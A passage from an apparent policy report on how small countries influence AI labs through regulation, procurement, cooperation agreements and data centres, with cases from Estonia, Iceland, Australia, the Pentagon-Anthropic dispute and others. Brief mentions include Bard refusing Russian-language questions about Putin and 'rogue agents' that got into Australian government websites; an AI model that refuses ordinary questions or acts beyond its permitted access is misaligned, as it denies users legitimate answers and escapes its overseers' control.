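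The UAE also brings much more than users. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a data centre partnership under which the UAE would become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide, and mentions an Emirati commitment to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman signed four more agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, covering government services, energy, investment and education. In a related pilot, AI will help check food imports against regulations, while officials make the final decisions (Free Press Journal, *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*, 2026).

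These newer agreements mostly concern how the government will use AI and would not require a different model. New Zealand could sign a similar agreement, but it could not easily offer the capital that may have helped the UAE get its own version.

### Comparing answers across countries

Researchers could check OpenAI's promises by asking ChatGPT the same questions from many countries on the same day and comparing the answers. They would have to repeat each question, because ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time, and use new accounts so that earlier conversations did not affect the answers. If OpenAI keeps its promises, most answers that leave something out for legal reasons would include a notice, and researchers could count these notices.

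The better-known audits have compared chatbots' answers across languages. In 2023, Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh asked three chatbots political questions in English, Russian and Ukrainian, and found that Bard often declined to answer Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin. In 2024, the European non-profit AI Forensics found that Microsoft's Copilot blocked election questions much more consistently in some languages than in others.

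When a model behaves differently across languages, its behaviour depends on the language used rather than the user's country, so a Russian speaker in Israel would have got the same refusals from Bard as one in Moscow. Language can serve as a rough kind of localisation for a country that has its own, such as Estonia or Denmark. This does not work for Australia or New Zealand, because a rule for English would affect hundreds of millions of people elsewhere.

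### The cases together

The table sorts twelve cases by their main result. Population is only a rough guide to how much a market is worth to a lab, but labs have not published revenue for most of these places.

| Result | Case | Trigger | Population (millions) | Reach | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly worldwide | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Temporary privacy ban | 59 | Data switch for all, opt-out form for Europe, age question for Italy | 4 weeks |
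| Partly worldwide | Grok images, 2026 | Blocks by three countries, investigations elsewhere | 435 | Editing limits everywhere, more where the images are illegal | 4 days after the first block |
| Local version | DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Privacy regulator | 52 | South Korea | 10 weeks |
| Local version | ChatGPT for the Emirati government | Partnership | 11 | Government users | In development in February 2026 |
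| Late launch | Bard in the EU, 2023 | Irish regulator's questions | 450 | EU | 9 weeks |
| Late launch | Bard in Canada, 2024 | No public order | 40 | Canada | 9 months |
| Late launch | Claude in Canada, 2024 | No public order | 40 | Canada | 8 months |
| Late launch | Sora in Europe, 2025 | No public order | 530 | EEA, Britain, Switzerland | 12 weeks |
| Withdrawal | DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | Privacy order | 59 | Italy | Still in force in March 2026 |
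| Withdrawal | Multimodal Llama in the EU, 2024 | Uncertainty about regulation | 450 | EU developers | At least two model generations |
| Withdrawal | Chatbots in Hong Kong | Labs' own decision | 7.5 | Hong Kong | From launch |
| Split | Companion apps in Australia, 2026 | Safety codes | 28 | Age checks, blocks or no response | 6 months to comply |

Two cases led to partly worldwide changes, two to local versions, four to late launches and three to withdrawals, while services in Australia responded in different ways. Four of these cases involve small, high-usage markets from the usage figures above: South Korea, Canada, Switzerland and Australia. None of the four clearly obtained a worldwide change.

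We can't tell from these counts how often each result happens, because people mostly record public disputes. If a regulator in Wellington phones a lab about a dangerous answer and the lab fixes it the same week, neither has much reason to announce it. The table probably understates how often labs comply, especially with requests that take little work. It also leaves out launches that a lab never planned because it expected trouble, which would add to the count of withdrawals. Refusals are easy to miss too, because a small country may never follow up after a lab ignores its letter.

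### What explains the results

Market size predicts little in these cases. Meta withheld a model from the EU, the largest single market in the table, and Italy got more from OpenAI than Canada got from Google. DeepSeek responded in opposite ways to two countries of nearly equal size. Size may help explain who waits longest for a launch, as Canada did. It may also matter more for expensive demands, but the table includes very few of those.

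Divisibility is a better explanation, and the best evidence for it comes from comparing changes within a single case. In Italy, every condition involved the same market, lab and regulator. OpenAI offered the data switch to everyone, which lost it some training data but annoyed nobody, and asked the age question only in Italy, where it would put off the fewest new users. xAI similarly treated editing photographs of real people, which had caused the scandal, differently from generating new images, which it blocked only where the law required. Both choices are what the compliance formula predicts.

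Both of the partly worldwide changes also followed heavy publicity and pressure from several governments at once. After Italy's ban, regulators in Spain, France, Poland and Germany opened investigations of ChatGPT, and Europe's data protection authorities set up a joint task force. We can't separate the effects of publicity and official action, because there are only two cases and the two came together in both.

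DeepSeek is a counterexample. It met both conditions in early 2025, when newspapers worldwide covered the risks to users' data, and Taiwan, Australia and others banned the app from government devices within weeks. DeepSeek still made no comparable worldwide change, although it settled with South Korea and stayed out of Italy. Pressure from several countries probably works better on a company whose other business depends on those governments' goodwill. OpenAI and X, for example, both had much more business at stake in Europe than a single feature.

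## Government purchasing conditions

Governments also buy AI for their own offices, schools and hospitals, and they can refuse to sign until a product meets their conditions. Setting conditions usually requires no new law, and the public keeps access to the ordinary model if the talks fail. But these conditions cover only what the government buys, so other users get the change only if the lab decides to make it for everyone.

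### Where behaviour comes into a purchase

Suppose a health department wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions. The table shows what public buyers typically ask at each step and what this department could ask about the model's behaviour.

| Step | Typical questions | Possible questions about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What will it cost, and does it work with our software? | Will it ask for a child's weight before discussing a dose? |
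| Security assessment | Where does the supplier keep the data, and who can read it? | Can a user trick it into revealing another patient's details? |
| Contract clauses | Will the supplier keep our data out of training? | What error rate breaches the contract? |
| Acceptance tests | Does the software run and connect? | How do clinicians rate its answers to a fixed set of questions? |
| Monitoring | How often does the service fail? | Do the answers get worse after a model update? |
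| Renewal | Is the price still reasonable? | Do rival models now do better on the same questions? |

A government department buying a chatbot has the most influence before it signs, while several suppliers still want the contract. Once staff depend on the chatbot, changing supplier means moving data, retraining people and repeating tests on the new system.

A chatbot can pass a government department's acceptance test and still make many dangerous mistakes in use. If it answers 300 realistic questions without a dangerous mistake, the department can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below 1%. At 10,000 conversations a day, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 100 dangerous answers daily.

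Test results also go out of date, because labs replace their models every few months and government contracts often last for years. The department needs notice of each new version, time to repeat the tests, and the right to end the contract if the new version fails them. A lab can grant all three without changing the model. If the contract leaves them out, a clause about behaviour may protect the department only against faults in a model the lab has since retired.

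Many public bodies buy AI through a cloud company or a consultancy, which can add instructions and filters but can't retrain the model. If a chatbot fails a test, the seller will probably add a filter or switch to another lab's model, in which case the first lab may never learn why it lost the sale.

### The rules in Australia, Canada and Singapore

Rules on data and security are firmer and more common than rules on how a model behaves. In Australia, agencies must use certified hosting providers for data classified as "protected", and the government checks who owns and controls those providers. A binding government ban on DeepSeek also requires agencies to "prevent the access, use or installation" of its products, according to Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no327*.

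Australia's model clauses for AI contracts are optional. The government published the second version on March 17, 2025 (Hogan Lovells, *Australia’s Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement*). Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) explain in *New model clauses for AI* that the clauses cover sellers who use AI to provide a service and sellers who help an agency develop its own AI tools. The Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the Australian government on buying technology, offers a contract template as "guidance only" and tells buyers to add clauses for any risks the template leaves out.

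One of the clauses bars sellers from using banned AI systems. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* points out that sellers must also check their own suppliers, and may not yet be able to prove to an auditor that they have done so. Even a simple ban on a named product is hard to verify. A clause requiring "fair" or "reliable" answers would be even harder to verify, unless the contract specified which answers would breach it.

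The Digital Transformation Agency's 102-page *Australian Government AI technical standard* deals with behaviour more directly, covering an AI system's whole life, including testing before launch and monitoring afterwards. In December 2025, the agency was also preparing a committee to advise on high-risk uses (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). These measures make the public body that uses the AI responsible for this work. If a model does badly, that body can decide not to use it, but the lab has no duty to fix it.

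The Australian government also planned an in-house chatbot for its staff, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. The government could write that chatbot's system instructions itself.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is binding, but it covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Departments must assess a system's likely impact, test it for unintended bias before launch and monitor the results. When a company owns the software, the government must keep the "right to access and test" it. An assistant that helps officials draft emails would mostly fall outside the directive. The right to test doesn't oblige a lab to change anything, so a department that wants changes still needs to be willing to drop the product.

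Singapore relies more on voluntary testing. Its government set up the AI Verify Foundation, which offers a free toolkit, Project Moonshot, for testing language models. In a 2025 pilot, the foundation matched 17 organisations that used AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested finished applications because the same model can be safe in one service and unsafe in another.

Singapore's government technology agency also built LionGuard, a filter that detects harmful content in Singlish, the local form of English. General filters often miss this content. LionGuard lets the government change what users of its own services see without asking an AI lab to change its model.

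### Estonia's tutor

Estonia went beyond contract terms and helped design the product. In early 2025, OpenAI agreed to provide Estonia's secondary schools with ChatGPT Edu. The country was already among the top 15 for ChatGPT use, with one active account for every four citizens.

Estonia turned down the standard version of ChatGPT and worked with OpenAI on a tutor that asks questions, according to notes for the podcast Education Futures. In an example from Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a student asks for an essay about Greek gods. Ordinary ChatGPT writes it, while the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time.

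Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for how the AI Leap programme's app should behave, such as helping students plan and notice their own mistakes. These criteria are unusually precise for a public purchase. The programme keeps testing the app against them after the acceptance tests and adjusts it when it falls short.

Estonia also insisted that OpenAI not train its models on students' conversations, and that the app recognise signs of distress and direct students to Estonian support services. In *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Ivo Visak, the head of AI Leap, told Thian that a chatbot should give Estonian teenagers the local emergency number, 112, instead of 911. He said AI Leap was still pressing its partners for clear local versions of their safety rules for under-18s.

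Thian reports that AI Leap's staff refine the app's system instructions. As far as the public accounts show, Estonia therefore got a local version through the layers that are easiest to change, rather than through a separately trained model.

The programme's first-year budget was €4 million, half from the state and half from private partners, and some of it had to pay for teacher training and research. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so even if the whole budget had gone to OpenAI, it would have equalled about three hours of that revenue.

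Estonia had other things to offer. It brought in almost all of its upper secondary schools, and the University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI. OpenAI can show the results to other governments. In January 2026, OpenAI launched Education for Countries, a programme that lets countries adapt ChatGPT Edu and study mode to their own priorities. By May, according to OpenAI (2026), the programme included Greece, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Jordan and others, and Singapore was joining.

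Estonia could get a custom product from OpenAI despite its small budget. Setting this precedent may help OpenAI rather than hurt it, because each government that copies Estonia is a new customer to whom it could sell a similar product.

Whether Estonia changed ChatGPT itself is less clear. OpenAI released study mode, which also asks guiding questions, to users worldwide in July 2025, months after the Estonian agreement but half a year before Estonian students got their app. Anthropic had introduced a similar mode that April, and Google did so in August. Teachers in many countries wanted such a tool, so Estonia may have contributed to study mode but probably did not cause it. Study mode is also a weaker change because users choose when to turn it on.

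Buying an app gives the Estonian government limited influence over the AI that students use, because it can make its own app ask questions but students can still get a finished essay from ordinary ChatGPT. Apolitical reports that between 64% and 90% of Estonian students used commercial AI tools for schoolwork before the programme. In May 2026, 5,705 students used the government's app, about 29% of the 19,674 with invitations, according to slides from TI-Hüpe (2026), the foundation that runs AI Leap. Students in TI-Hüpe's survey rated the app 3.07, against a target of 4.2. Some complained that it asked too many questions, and some preferred ordinary ChatGPT. Only 182 students answered, so the exact score means little.

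TI-Hüpe plans to make the app's behaviour more flexible in 2026/27. Whether it should depends on whether the questions help students learn. OpenAI's November report on AI in schools contains no measured learning results yet, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary. In the report, OpenAI advises governments to commission independent evaluations that the supplier cannot refuse.

Estonia has already commissioned an independent study of the programme's risks. TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* lists the risks that an outside supplier's app might convey values that conflict with Estonia's and that the supplier might raise its prices. An app built in Estonia might avoid both, but the study warns that it could be less capable and less secure. Estonia has also arranged a version of Google's Gemini, and the plan was for students to choose between the two, according to The Innovator.

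### Icelandic in GPT-4

Iceland, a country of about 400,000 people, got involved before a model's release because it wanted better Icelandic. Its president led a delegation to OpenAI in 2022. Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, had tried to adapt the older GPT-3 with 300,000 Icelandic examples, but the results were disappointing.

Miðeind organised 40 volunteers, who wrote prompts for GPT-4 and then rated and corrected its answers. OpenAI used this feedback in post-training and presented Iceland as a partner when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. The model still made grammatical mistakes in Icelandic, but any improvement was part of the standard GPT-4, so Icelandic speakers outside Iceland received it too.

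Iceland's work with OpenAI is one of the clearest cases of a very small country contributing to a worldwide change in a frontier model. The change cost OpenAI little, nobody objected to it, and expert volunteers helped with the work. Later models from several labs write much better Icelandic, but larger models have improved in most small languages, so the volunteers are responsible for only part of the improvement. Miðeind now publishes a ranking of models on Icelandic tasks, which any lab can use to find its model's weak points. The Estonian Language Institute has started a similar benchmark that also covers Estonian culture and safety.

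In November 2025, Iceland's education ministry and Anthropic announced a pilot that gave hundreds of teachers access to Claude, along with training and support. They did not announce any change to the model. By then Iceland could choose among several models that already handled Icelandic, so it needed less from a lab than it had in 2022.

### What Washington asks of the models it buys

The United States federal government is a far larger customer than any country discussed so far, and spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts of all kinds. If it can't get a lab to change a model through purchasing, a small country probably can't either.

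In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Models must be truthful, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour ideological positions such as diversity, equity and inclusion. A supplier that breaks these terms may have to pay for its model's removal.

The White House budget office issued detailed guidance that December. It told agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to ask suppliers for documents about the model, their usage policy and a way for users to report biased answers. The guidance set no numerical limit on bias, so a lab could meet much of it with paperwork, although an agency could still cancel a contract over the model's answers.

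OpenAI published a test of political bias in its models in October 2025, and Anthropic published one the following month. Both labs described work on the models they sell to everyone, so if the order prompted any of that work, it also affected users in other countries. But both labs had been working on political neutrality before the order, and many private customers want it too. The order may have led the labs to publish more without changing the models much.

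American national security agencies obtained a clearer change in model behavior. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models that refuse less often when handling classified material. Claude Gov is a separate version for one buyer, the American government, and other countries did not receive it.

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's access for $1, and Google offered its service for 47 cents. These prices are a poor measure of how much the labs wanted the government's business, because they evidently expected to gain more from later sales, influence or prestige. A small government might get a similar discount, but its endorsement would be worth less to the labs.

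### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense in July 2025. That maximum equalled about 4% of the company's revenue that year. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning nearly $200 million a day.

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contract with the military still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

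On March 3, Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a supply chain risk. The department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Trump also banned Anthropic across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. No small country could do nearly as much damage to an American lab by cancelling a contract.

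Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the decisions in two courts and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The judge also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The court accepted the department's concern that an overly restricted model might stop working during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it.

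On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision would let the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

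The Pentagon did not get Anthropic to drop either restriction. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, far more than the contract was worth. The company presumably expected giving way to be worse, since it might have lost staff or customers who trusted its promises, or had to go against its own view of what its model should do. Refusing also won it some customers, and within days Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

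The Pentagon got much of what it wanted from other suppliers. xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard. Hours after Anthropic's deadline passed, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. OpenAI's contract allowed all lawful uses, but the company said the contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added more explicit wording on surveillance within days.

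Competition therefore helped both sides. The Pentagon could replace Claude with another frontier model when Anthropic refused its demand. But OpenAI's additional terms suggest that Anthropic's public refusal made it harder for a rival to accept the demand without any limits.

A small country can use competition in the same way if at least one suitable supplier accepts its terms. Estonia could move students to Gemini if OpenAI refused to preserve the tutor's behaviour, though it would have to adapt and test the new version. Buying jointly with other countries might make refusal more expensive for the labs.

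## Local offices, data centres and cooperation agreements

Purchasing conditions cover only what a government buys. A government can also try to attract a lab's office or data centre, or sign a cooperation agreement with the lab. In 2026, Anthropic opened offices in Sydney, Seoul and Singapore and signed a memorandum of understanding with each national government.

### What a local presence gives a government

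A government can gain four things when a lab sets up in its country:

- Staff: a court or parliamentary committee can order someone who works in Sydney to appear, but it can't force an executive in San Francisco to.
- Assets: courts can seize money or equipment to pay a fine, and officials can refuse permits for anything the company wants to build.
- A legal establishment: a company's registered office can give the country's regulators jurisdiction over it.
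- A channel for requests: a local manager can take a ministry's complaint to the people who train the model.

A channel helps only while the lab wants to cooperate, but a government can use a company's local staff and assets to put pressure on it even when it doesn't, as a dispute between X and Brazil showed. After X refused to block certain user accounts, a Supreme Court judge threatened to arrest its representative in Brazil. X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024, and the judge then blocked X throughout the country for having no representative. The judge also took money for X's fines from the Brazilian bank accounts of X and of Starlink, another company led by Elon Musk. X blocked the user accounts in Brazil, named a new representative and returned in October.

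X had far more to lose in Brazil, which has over 200 million people, than a lab would in New Zealand. But assets that a court can seize would help a small country too, because they make a lab more likely to pay its fines. In the third example in the table of demands above, the lab refused an election rule because complying would cost $108 million a year and the expected penalty was $60 million. If local assets doubled the chance of having to pay, the expected penalty would rise to $120 million and the lab would comply.

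A sales office adds little to a country's influence over how a model behaves. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports 12 job openings at Anthropic's Singapore office on the day it opened, in areas such as sales, marketing, recruitment and finance. *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore* (Young and Yeo, 2026) reports that the company had no plans for research there. Singapore's parliament could question the office's staff, but they don't train Claude.

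### Ireland and Grok's training data

X runs its European business from Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes the lead in applying EU data protection law to it. In May 2024, X started using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, but users couldn't opt out until July. The Irish regulator took X to the High Court in August. Within days, X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected from Europeans between May 7 and August 1, and in September it made that commitment permanent.

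Ireland has only about 5.4 million people, but it got X to leave some users' posts out of the training data for Grok, which is available worldwide. This probably had little effect on Grok's answers, because X still had everyone else's posts.

The promise covered only those twelve weeks of posts. In April 2025, the regulator opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' posts to train Grok. It had announced no decision by February 2026, when it opened a second inquiry into Grok's sexualised images.

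Ireland was acting for the whole EU, but a lab's office in Sydney gives Australia no such say over how the lab treats New Zealanders. The office mainly makes Australian law easier to enforce. An office in one country can even weaken another country's regulator. Italy's ChatGPT case moved to Ireland because OpenAI had an office in Dublin.

### South Korea's domestic representatives

A country can also require a foreign company to appoint a local representative. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires this of AI companies that have no address or office in the country and meet one of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year, 10 billion won earned from AI services, or an average of a million Korean users a day. The representative must report to the government on the company's safety measures, and the law treats the representative's breaches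 as the company's own.

The rule gives the ministry a representative to contact, but very little leverage. The maximum fine for not naming one is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Anthropic earned that much about every nine seconds in the third quarter of 2026. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Anthropic has since opened an office in Seoul, so the duty should no longer apply to it. *Anthropic opens Seoul office with South Korea deals* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company also signed a memorandum with the Ministry of Science and ICT. The agreement includes safety evaluations of Anthropic's models in Korean with the Korea AI Safety Institute. These evaluations may help users more than the representative rule does, because they could find faults that English-language tests miss.

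### What the agreements of 2026 contain

Australia's agreement with Anthropic is the most fully documented. The CEO, Dario Amodei, signed it in Canberra on April 1, and the full text is in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic agreed to hold technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute, to study the economy using its data on Claude usage, and to follow the government's expectations for data centres. The government promised almost nothing specific in return. The agreement has no legal effect and gives Anthropic no advantage in purchasing, grants or regulation.

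Only one phrase in the agreement concerns how Claude behaves. In a clause about the public service, the two sides agree to explore opportunities for collaboration, including "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values". The agreement doesn't list those values or provide a way to test for them. Anthropic could reasonably argue that the Claude it already sells reflects them.

In its own announcement, Anthropic went further and promised to share findings about its models' capabilities and risks and to take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The signed text mentions only exchanges and collaborations, so Anthropic can decide how many evaluations to hold and on which models.

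Australia wasn't asking for much more. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) later released, under freedom of information law, the brief it had prepared for ministers meeting Amodei. The government aimed to encourage Anthropic to invest, mark the signing, and stress the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society. Officials described the memorandum as a "head agreement", under which departments might later negotiate details on subjects such as AI safety. One of those later agreements could still include a request about Claude's behaviour. The department's *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026) came three weeks after Anthropic's.

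Singapore's memorandum with Anthropic, signed on October 14, focuses more on safety. Under it, Anthropic plans exchanges with Singapore's safety institutions on evaluating models, testing standards and responding to incidents (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). Young and Yeo report that Anthropic has worked with Singaporean institutions since 2023, including on tests for harmful answers in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. If Anthropic fixed a fault that such tests found in Malay, speakers in Malaysia and Indonesia would benefit too.

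Anthropic's head of policy for the region, Michael Sellitto, also said the company would tell governments about worrying incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can", which leaves Anthropic to judge how quickly that is. The EU has the legal power to demand documents and request access to models, but Constantin notes that its AI Office has struggled to get the access it wants.

OpenAI's agreements are mostly about economic development. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced that OpenAI would commit more than S$300 million, with an applied AI lab at the centre of the partnership. Godde reported in *Premier pens deal with ChatGPT developer on US trip* that South Australia had signed a memorandum with OpenAI in August, probably the first between an Australian state and a major AI company. The state's premier, Peter Malinauskas, said the agreement would help develop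 skills, speed up research and attract investment.

| Agreement | Main promises | Anything on model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Australia, April | Safety exchanges, economic data, compliance with data centre expectations | Explore ensuring that models "reflect democratic values" |
| OpenAI and Singapore, May | More than S$300 million, an applied AI lab, training | None reported |
| Anthropic and South Korea, June | Responsible use in the public sector, safety work | Safety evaluations in Korean |
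| OpenAI and South Australia, August | Skills, research, investment | None reported |
| Anthropic and Singapore, October | Exchanges on testing and incidents, skills, economic data | Evaluation of models, with no promised changes |

The Australian text rules out legal effect, and reports on the other agreements mention no duty that a court could enforce. South Australia soon turned to a stronger tool, a royal commission on AI, which InDaily reported in *SA govt spearheads AI Royal Commission as cost questioned* (2026) within days of the OpenAI signing. Unlike a memorandum, which relies on goodwill, a royal commission can summon witnesses and demand documents, at least from people and companies within its jurisdiction.

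On the same trip, Malinauskas met Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. According to the premier, Cook said that Australia's minimum age for social media had partly inspired new parental controls on Apple's devices. If so, Australia helped change a product sold worldwide, but through a law rather than a cooperation agreement.

### The argument for training models in Australia

Australian officials told a parliamentary hearing in September 2026 that the government would gain "access and influence" if labs trained frontier models in Australia, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026).

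The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, already uses the most advanced models available. Its head, Abigail Bradshaw, said this access depended entirely on a digital connection to the United States. The defence department's chief AI officer, Chris Crozier, said the military couldn't rely on offshore technology that someone could turn off after "a bad day".

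Hosting would solve only part of this problem. A copy of Claude running on Australian servers could keep working if an undersea cable failed. But if the US government ordered Anthropic to cut Australia off, Anthropic would have to comply wherever the servers were. To be safe from such an order, Australia would need its own copy of the model and the ability to run it without Anthropic. Training a model in Australia would not provide this either, because the lab could take the finished model away.

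Bradshaw also suggested that companies training in Australia could be forced to let the government test their newest models early and suggest safety improvements. This part of her argument is the most relevant to model behaviour, because a lab can change a model much more easily before release, and the change would then reach users everywhere. ASD currently learns about rogue agents largely from the media and voluntary conversations, she said, even though OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concerns models that got into Australian government websites.

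Australia's Parliament could require early testing from any lab that sells to Australians, even if the lab trains its models in another country. The requirement would be harder to avoid for a lab that trained in Australia, because delaying its Australian launch wouldn't exempt it. But the requirement would also give labs a reason to train elsewhere.

Cameron Gifford, a senior official in the prime minister's department, expected "much easier discussions" with companies that trained models locally, for example about preventing misuse that threatens people's lives. He may well be right, though labs can also talk to a country's police without having a data centre there.

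### The Queensland campus

Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre lease in September 2026, for part of a planned campus in Queensland that would begin operating in 2027, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* (2026). The A$32 billion project would have a peak capacity of 2.16 gigawatts. When complete, it would use up to 47 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day, about a quarter of Queensland's current use, according to MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026).

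The Queenslander's *Boom or bust?* (2026) reported that the state government and the regional council supported the project in September, while farmers worried about power and water. National environmental approval came in late November. The state then put off its own decision, according to Constantin's *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027* (2026). Radar Digital's *Queensland suspends license for Anthropic data center* (2026) reported that the pause would last 60 business days, to assess the effects on energy, water and local infrastructure.

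The national rules for data centres cover much the same subjects. The government published its expectations on March 23, 2026, after consulting Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to follow them nine days later. The ministers, Ayres and Charlton, welcomed that commitment in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*. In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government would make some standards mandatory. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) explains that large data centres would have to put as much power into the grid as they use, and meet rules on efficiency and water. By August, every state and territory except Queensland and the Northern Territory had agreed to the framework.

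None of these rules concerns what the models do. Queensland can refuse a permit, but it can't easily use that power to change Claude. A planning official who blocked a data centre because a chatbot flattered its users would probably lose in court, since the decision has to rest on planning grounds. Any law on AI safety would also come from the national government rather than the state.

### The copyright trade

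Labs want something from Australia too. If they trained models there, they would generally need permission to copy books, songs and articles. Copyright law mostly applies where the copying takes place, so a lab that trains in Texas can use an Australian novel under American law, which may be more favourable to it.

OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said the company could not build a training centre in Australia unless copyright law changed, according to Mediaweek's *OpenAI’s Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026). In April, as Anthropic considered building data centres, Amodei had asked to meet Treasurer Jim Chalmers about barriers to training, "particularly copyright reform", according to official notes cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026).

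The government ruled out a broad exception for AI training in October 2025. Documents from September 2026 show it considering a narrower one, which would let companies train on Australian works if they signed financial deals with a substantial number of rights holders. Platforms can similarly reduce the new news charge by signing deals with publishers. Many writers and musicians object that existing law is good enough and that a lab should have to make a deal with every owner whose work it uses.

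Jenna Priestley of the Attorney-General's Department gave the case for relaxing a copyright protection that does little against AI training abroad, in return for rules Australia could enforce. Australian rights holders currently have very limited control over their works and get little payment, because the training happens overseas. If it happened in Australia, the government would have more leverage over the terms.

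This trade is risky for Australia because OpenAI wants the law changed before it will discuss building, so Australia could give up the protection and still not get a training centre. Parliament could reduce this risk by limiting the exception to training done in Australia and to a fixed period. It could also add a condition about model behaviour, such as early testing by the AI Safety Institute. So far, the public discussion has been about investment and payment. If Australia grants copyright reform in return for these, it will no longer be able to bargain with one of the few things that labs have openly asked it for.

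### Leverage before and after construction

In 1971, the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power shifts from a foreign investor to the host country, a pattern now known as the obsolescing bargain. Before a company builds a mine, it can go elsewhere, so governments compete by offering generous terms. Afterwards, the company can't move the mine, so the government can raise taxes or add conditions.

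A data centre follows this pattern only in part. Nobody can move the buildings or the grid connection, but a company can ship the chips, which account for much of the cost, to another country. Anthropic also would not own the campus. When officials wrote their brief for the April meeting, it was building its own data centres only in the United States and renting space elsewhere. Much of the loss from a failed project in Queensland would therefore fall on the developer and its lenders, depending on how much rent Anthropic had promised to pay.

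Suppose Anthropic owed $1 billion a year for its Australian space and could recover 70% by letting others use it. Abandoning the space would cost it $300 million a year, raising the cost of leaving from $350 million in the earlier examples to $650 million. In the fourth example, where compliance cost $408 million and the expected penalty was $500 million, the lab would now comply instead of withdrawing.

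But the lab could stop selling Claude to Australians and keep the data centre running for customers in Asia. The data centre therefore gives the Australian government no extra leverage over the chatbot, unless the government makes permission to operate the centre depend on how the lab treats Australian users. The US government would probably object to that, as it has objected to Australia's news charge.

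The government also becomes more dependent. A state that has planned its power supply around one very large customer doesn't want to lose that customer, and neither do local workers and businesses. The rule that data centres must supply as much power as they use may limit this dependence by making the operators pay for more of the supply.

A government probably has its best chance after the lab has chosen a site but before the project has all its permits. Starting again elsewhere would then delay the lab, which is more harmful when computing is scarce. A computing shortage therefore makes Australia more valuable to a lab as a host, even though it makes the country less valuable as a customer. OpenAI, too, has been planning infrastructure in Australia, with the data centre company NEXTDC. If the national government put conditions into a binding contract at this stage, they would still apply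 after construction, whereas a memorandum would not bind the lab.

### Who gets the restricted models

Labs can also offer or withhold access to their models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company limited access to about 50 organisations. A government with access could find flaws in its own systems before attackers did. This would give it a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, even if Anthropic never threatened to cut it off.

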